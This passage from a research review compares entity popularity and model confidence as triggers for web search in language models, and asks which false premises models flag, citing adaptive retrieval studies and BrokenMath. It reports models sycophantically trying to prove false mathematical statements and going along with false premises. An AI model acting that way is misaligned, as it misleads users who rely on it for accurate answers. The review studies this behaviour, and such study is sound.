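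When the correct choice was "none of the above", models picked it 11% of the time and the most popular named option 34% of the time. Choosing a named option then is a little like going along with a false premise, because the correct answer requires rejecting every named option.

### Which is the better trigger for a web search?

Researchers have compared popularity and confidence most directly as ways to decide when a model should search for information. Searching takes time, and irrelevant results can mislead a model that already had the right answer. Mallen and colleagues proposed searching only when the question is about an unpopular entity. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists this method alongside methods that use the model's own uncertainty. Of these, FLARE drafts the next sentence and searches if any token in it has a low probability, DRAGIN combines token uncertainty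 with attention, and SeaKR uses the model's internal states.

In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether Llama 3.1 8B should search, using either the page views of the entities in a question or the uncertainty of the model's tokens. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer, for 500 questions from each of six datasets. The last column shows the score if every decision about whether to search were perfect.

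| Dataset | Never search | Always search | Popularity | Token uncertainty | Perfect decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 50.6 | 60.8 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 65.0 | 73.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 35.6 | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 16.4 |

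Popularity was never more than 2 points behind, and Marina and colleagues conclude that outside information that takes little compute can replace uncertainty estimates. Popularity does save computation, since page views are available before the model runs. But the small gap is weaker evidence for popularity than it seems, because on five of the six datasets the popularity classifier searched for 84% to 100% of questions, which is almost the same as always searching.

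On TriviaQA, where the popularity method searched for only 15% of questions, its score was slightly lower than with no searches. Token uncertainty did at least as well as the better of never searching and always searching on every dataset, while popularity fell short on three. These margins are tiny, since two points is ten questions out of 500, and both methods were far from perfect on most datasets.

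*Know Before You Fetch* (2026) cites a comparison of 35 methods in which simple uncertainty estimates often matched complex search systems in answer quality.

Counts from training text did much better than page views in a different study. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the four-trillion-token training text of the OLMo 2 models. It searches before answering if the names in a question appear in that text fewer than 1,000 times on average. It then checks each sentence the model writes, and if the sentence links two names that never appear within the same 1,000-token stretch of the training text, it searches and has the model rewrite the sentence.

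In one example, the model answered a question about a film director with the wrong name, Mario Camerini. DRAGIN measured low uncertainty on that name and high uncertainty on "II", a token from the question. The co-occurrence check caught the error because Camerini's name and the film never appeared together in the training text.

The table shows how OLMo 2 7B did on 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require facts from more than one article. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly.

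| Method | Correct answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 20.1% | 0 |
| One search for every question | 23.7% | 1.00 |
| Frequency check only | 27.6% | 0.76 |
| Co-occurrence check only | 30.2% | 1.82 |
| Both checks | 32.7% | 2.61 |

The confidence-based methods were less accurate than the frequency check alone, at 22.8% for DRAGIN, 22.9% for FLARE and 25.3% for SeaKR. The full system also helped models whose training text is private, with OLMo 2's training text as a stand-in. On the same dataset, GPT-5-chat scored 50.1% without searching and 59.7% with the full system, while the best alternative reached 51.0%.

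Min and colleagues also grouped the questions by how often the names in them appear in the training text. For names with 10 or fewer mentions, their system, QuCo-RAG, was 10 to 17 points better than not searching, while the confidence-based methods FLARE and DRAGIN added almost nothing. For names with 11 to 1,000 mentions, the confidence-based methods caught up somewhat. Above 1,000 mentions, they got worse while QuCo-RAG kept improving.

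The researchers suggest that models estimate their uncertainty poorly for rare names and are overconfident about common ones. If that also holds for false premises, confidence would predict flagging best for moderately famous people, and less well for someone as obscure as George Rankin or as famous as Albert Einstein.

However, QuCo-RAG differs from the other methods in its search queries as well as its trigger. It builds them from the name and relation in a doubtful sentence, which may account for some of its advantage. Its second check flags nothing when two names appear together, however they are related, so it would miss the claim that Zuckerberg founded Google. Marina and colleagues used page views, which barely track how often the rarest names appear.

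A signal that works well for deciding when to search may work poorly for deciding when to flag a false premise. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones, including those with false premises. Models declined more often when the search results contained direct evidence against the question.

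Such evidence may not exist for a little-known person. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) reports that on PopQA, where many entities are obscure, search can mislead the model by returning pages that look very similar to the right one.

### Which false premises does a model flag?

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) comes closer to testing whether confidence predicts flagging. It turned 504 mathematics competition problems from 2025 into false statements and asked models to prove them. For example, a problem that asked for all functions with a certain property became a request to show that a non-zero one exists, although none does. The paper counts a reply as sycophantic if it tries to prove the false statement. GPT-5, the best model tested, did this 29% of the time.

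Five models were asked to state their confidence in each reply. The two Qwen 3 models were more confident when they went along with the false statement, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 were usually more confident when they didn't. GPT-OSS 120B was about equally confident either way.

A rule that treated low confidence as a warning sign would therefore help with some models and make things worse with others. The best AUROC was 0.75, and a filter with that AUROC would discard many good answers along with the bad ones. Measures based on Qwen 3 4B's token probabilities did worse than its stated confidence.

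The researchers also tried to use confidence to improve replies. They sampled 16 replies from each Qwen model and kept either the most or the least confident one. The only clear improvement came from keeping Qwen 3 235B's least confident reply, which reduced sycophancy by 6.4 points.

Whether a model could solve the original problem predicted flagging more consistently. Solving the original resembles a direct knowledge check, because the original doesn't contain the false statement. The table shows how often five of the ten models tried to prove the false versions of proof problems.

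| Model | Solved the original | Didn't solve the original |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 55.6% | 83.5% |

Every model was more sycophantic on problems it hadn't solved, though the difference was negligible for GPT-OSS 120B. Models still accepted many false statements they should have been able to disprove. Lachenmaier and colleagues found the same pattern when they grouped GPT-4o's answers by how firmly it knew a party's position. This is the best evidence that confidence in the fact predicts flagging better than answer confidence does.

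The comparison has limits. Petrov and colleagues count a reply as non-sycophantic if it proves the correct statement without flagging the error, although such replies were rare for most models. They also used a language model to judge the proofs. Harder problems may have false versions that are harder to spot. The study provides no evidence about popularity because it deliberately used recent problems that the models were unlikely to have seen.

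In some models, answer confidence may vary too little to predict anything. Pandey and colleagues found that Apple's on-device model assigned close to 100% confidence to its answers to factual questions, almost regardless of whether they were right.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used popularity and confidence together to predict flagging. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* tested a different predictor, whether a false claim about a politician described a likely or unlikely scenario. The GPT and Llama models rejected significantly more of the claims that described unlikely scenarios.

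This fits the results on CREPE and the Moses illusion, but it isn't an effect of popularity, since the politicians were all well known. A claim's plausibility may therefore matter as much as its subject's popularity or the model's confidence in its answer.
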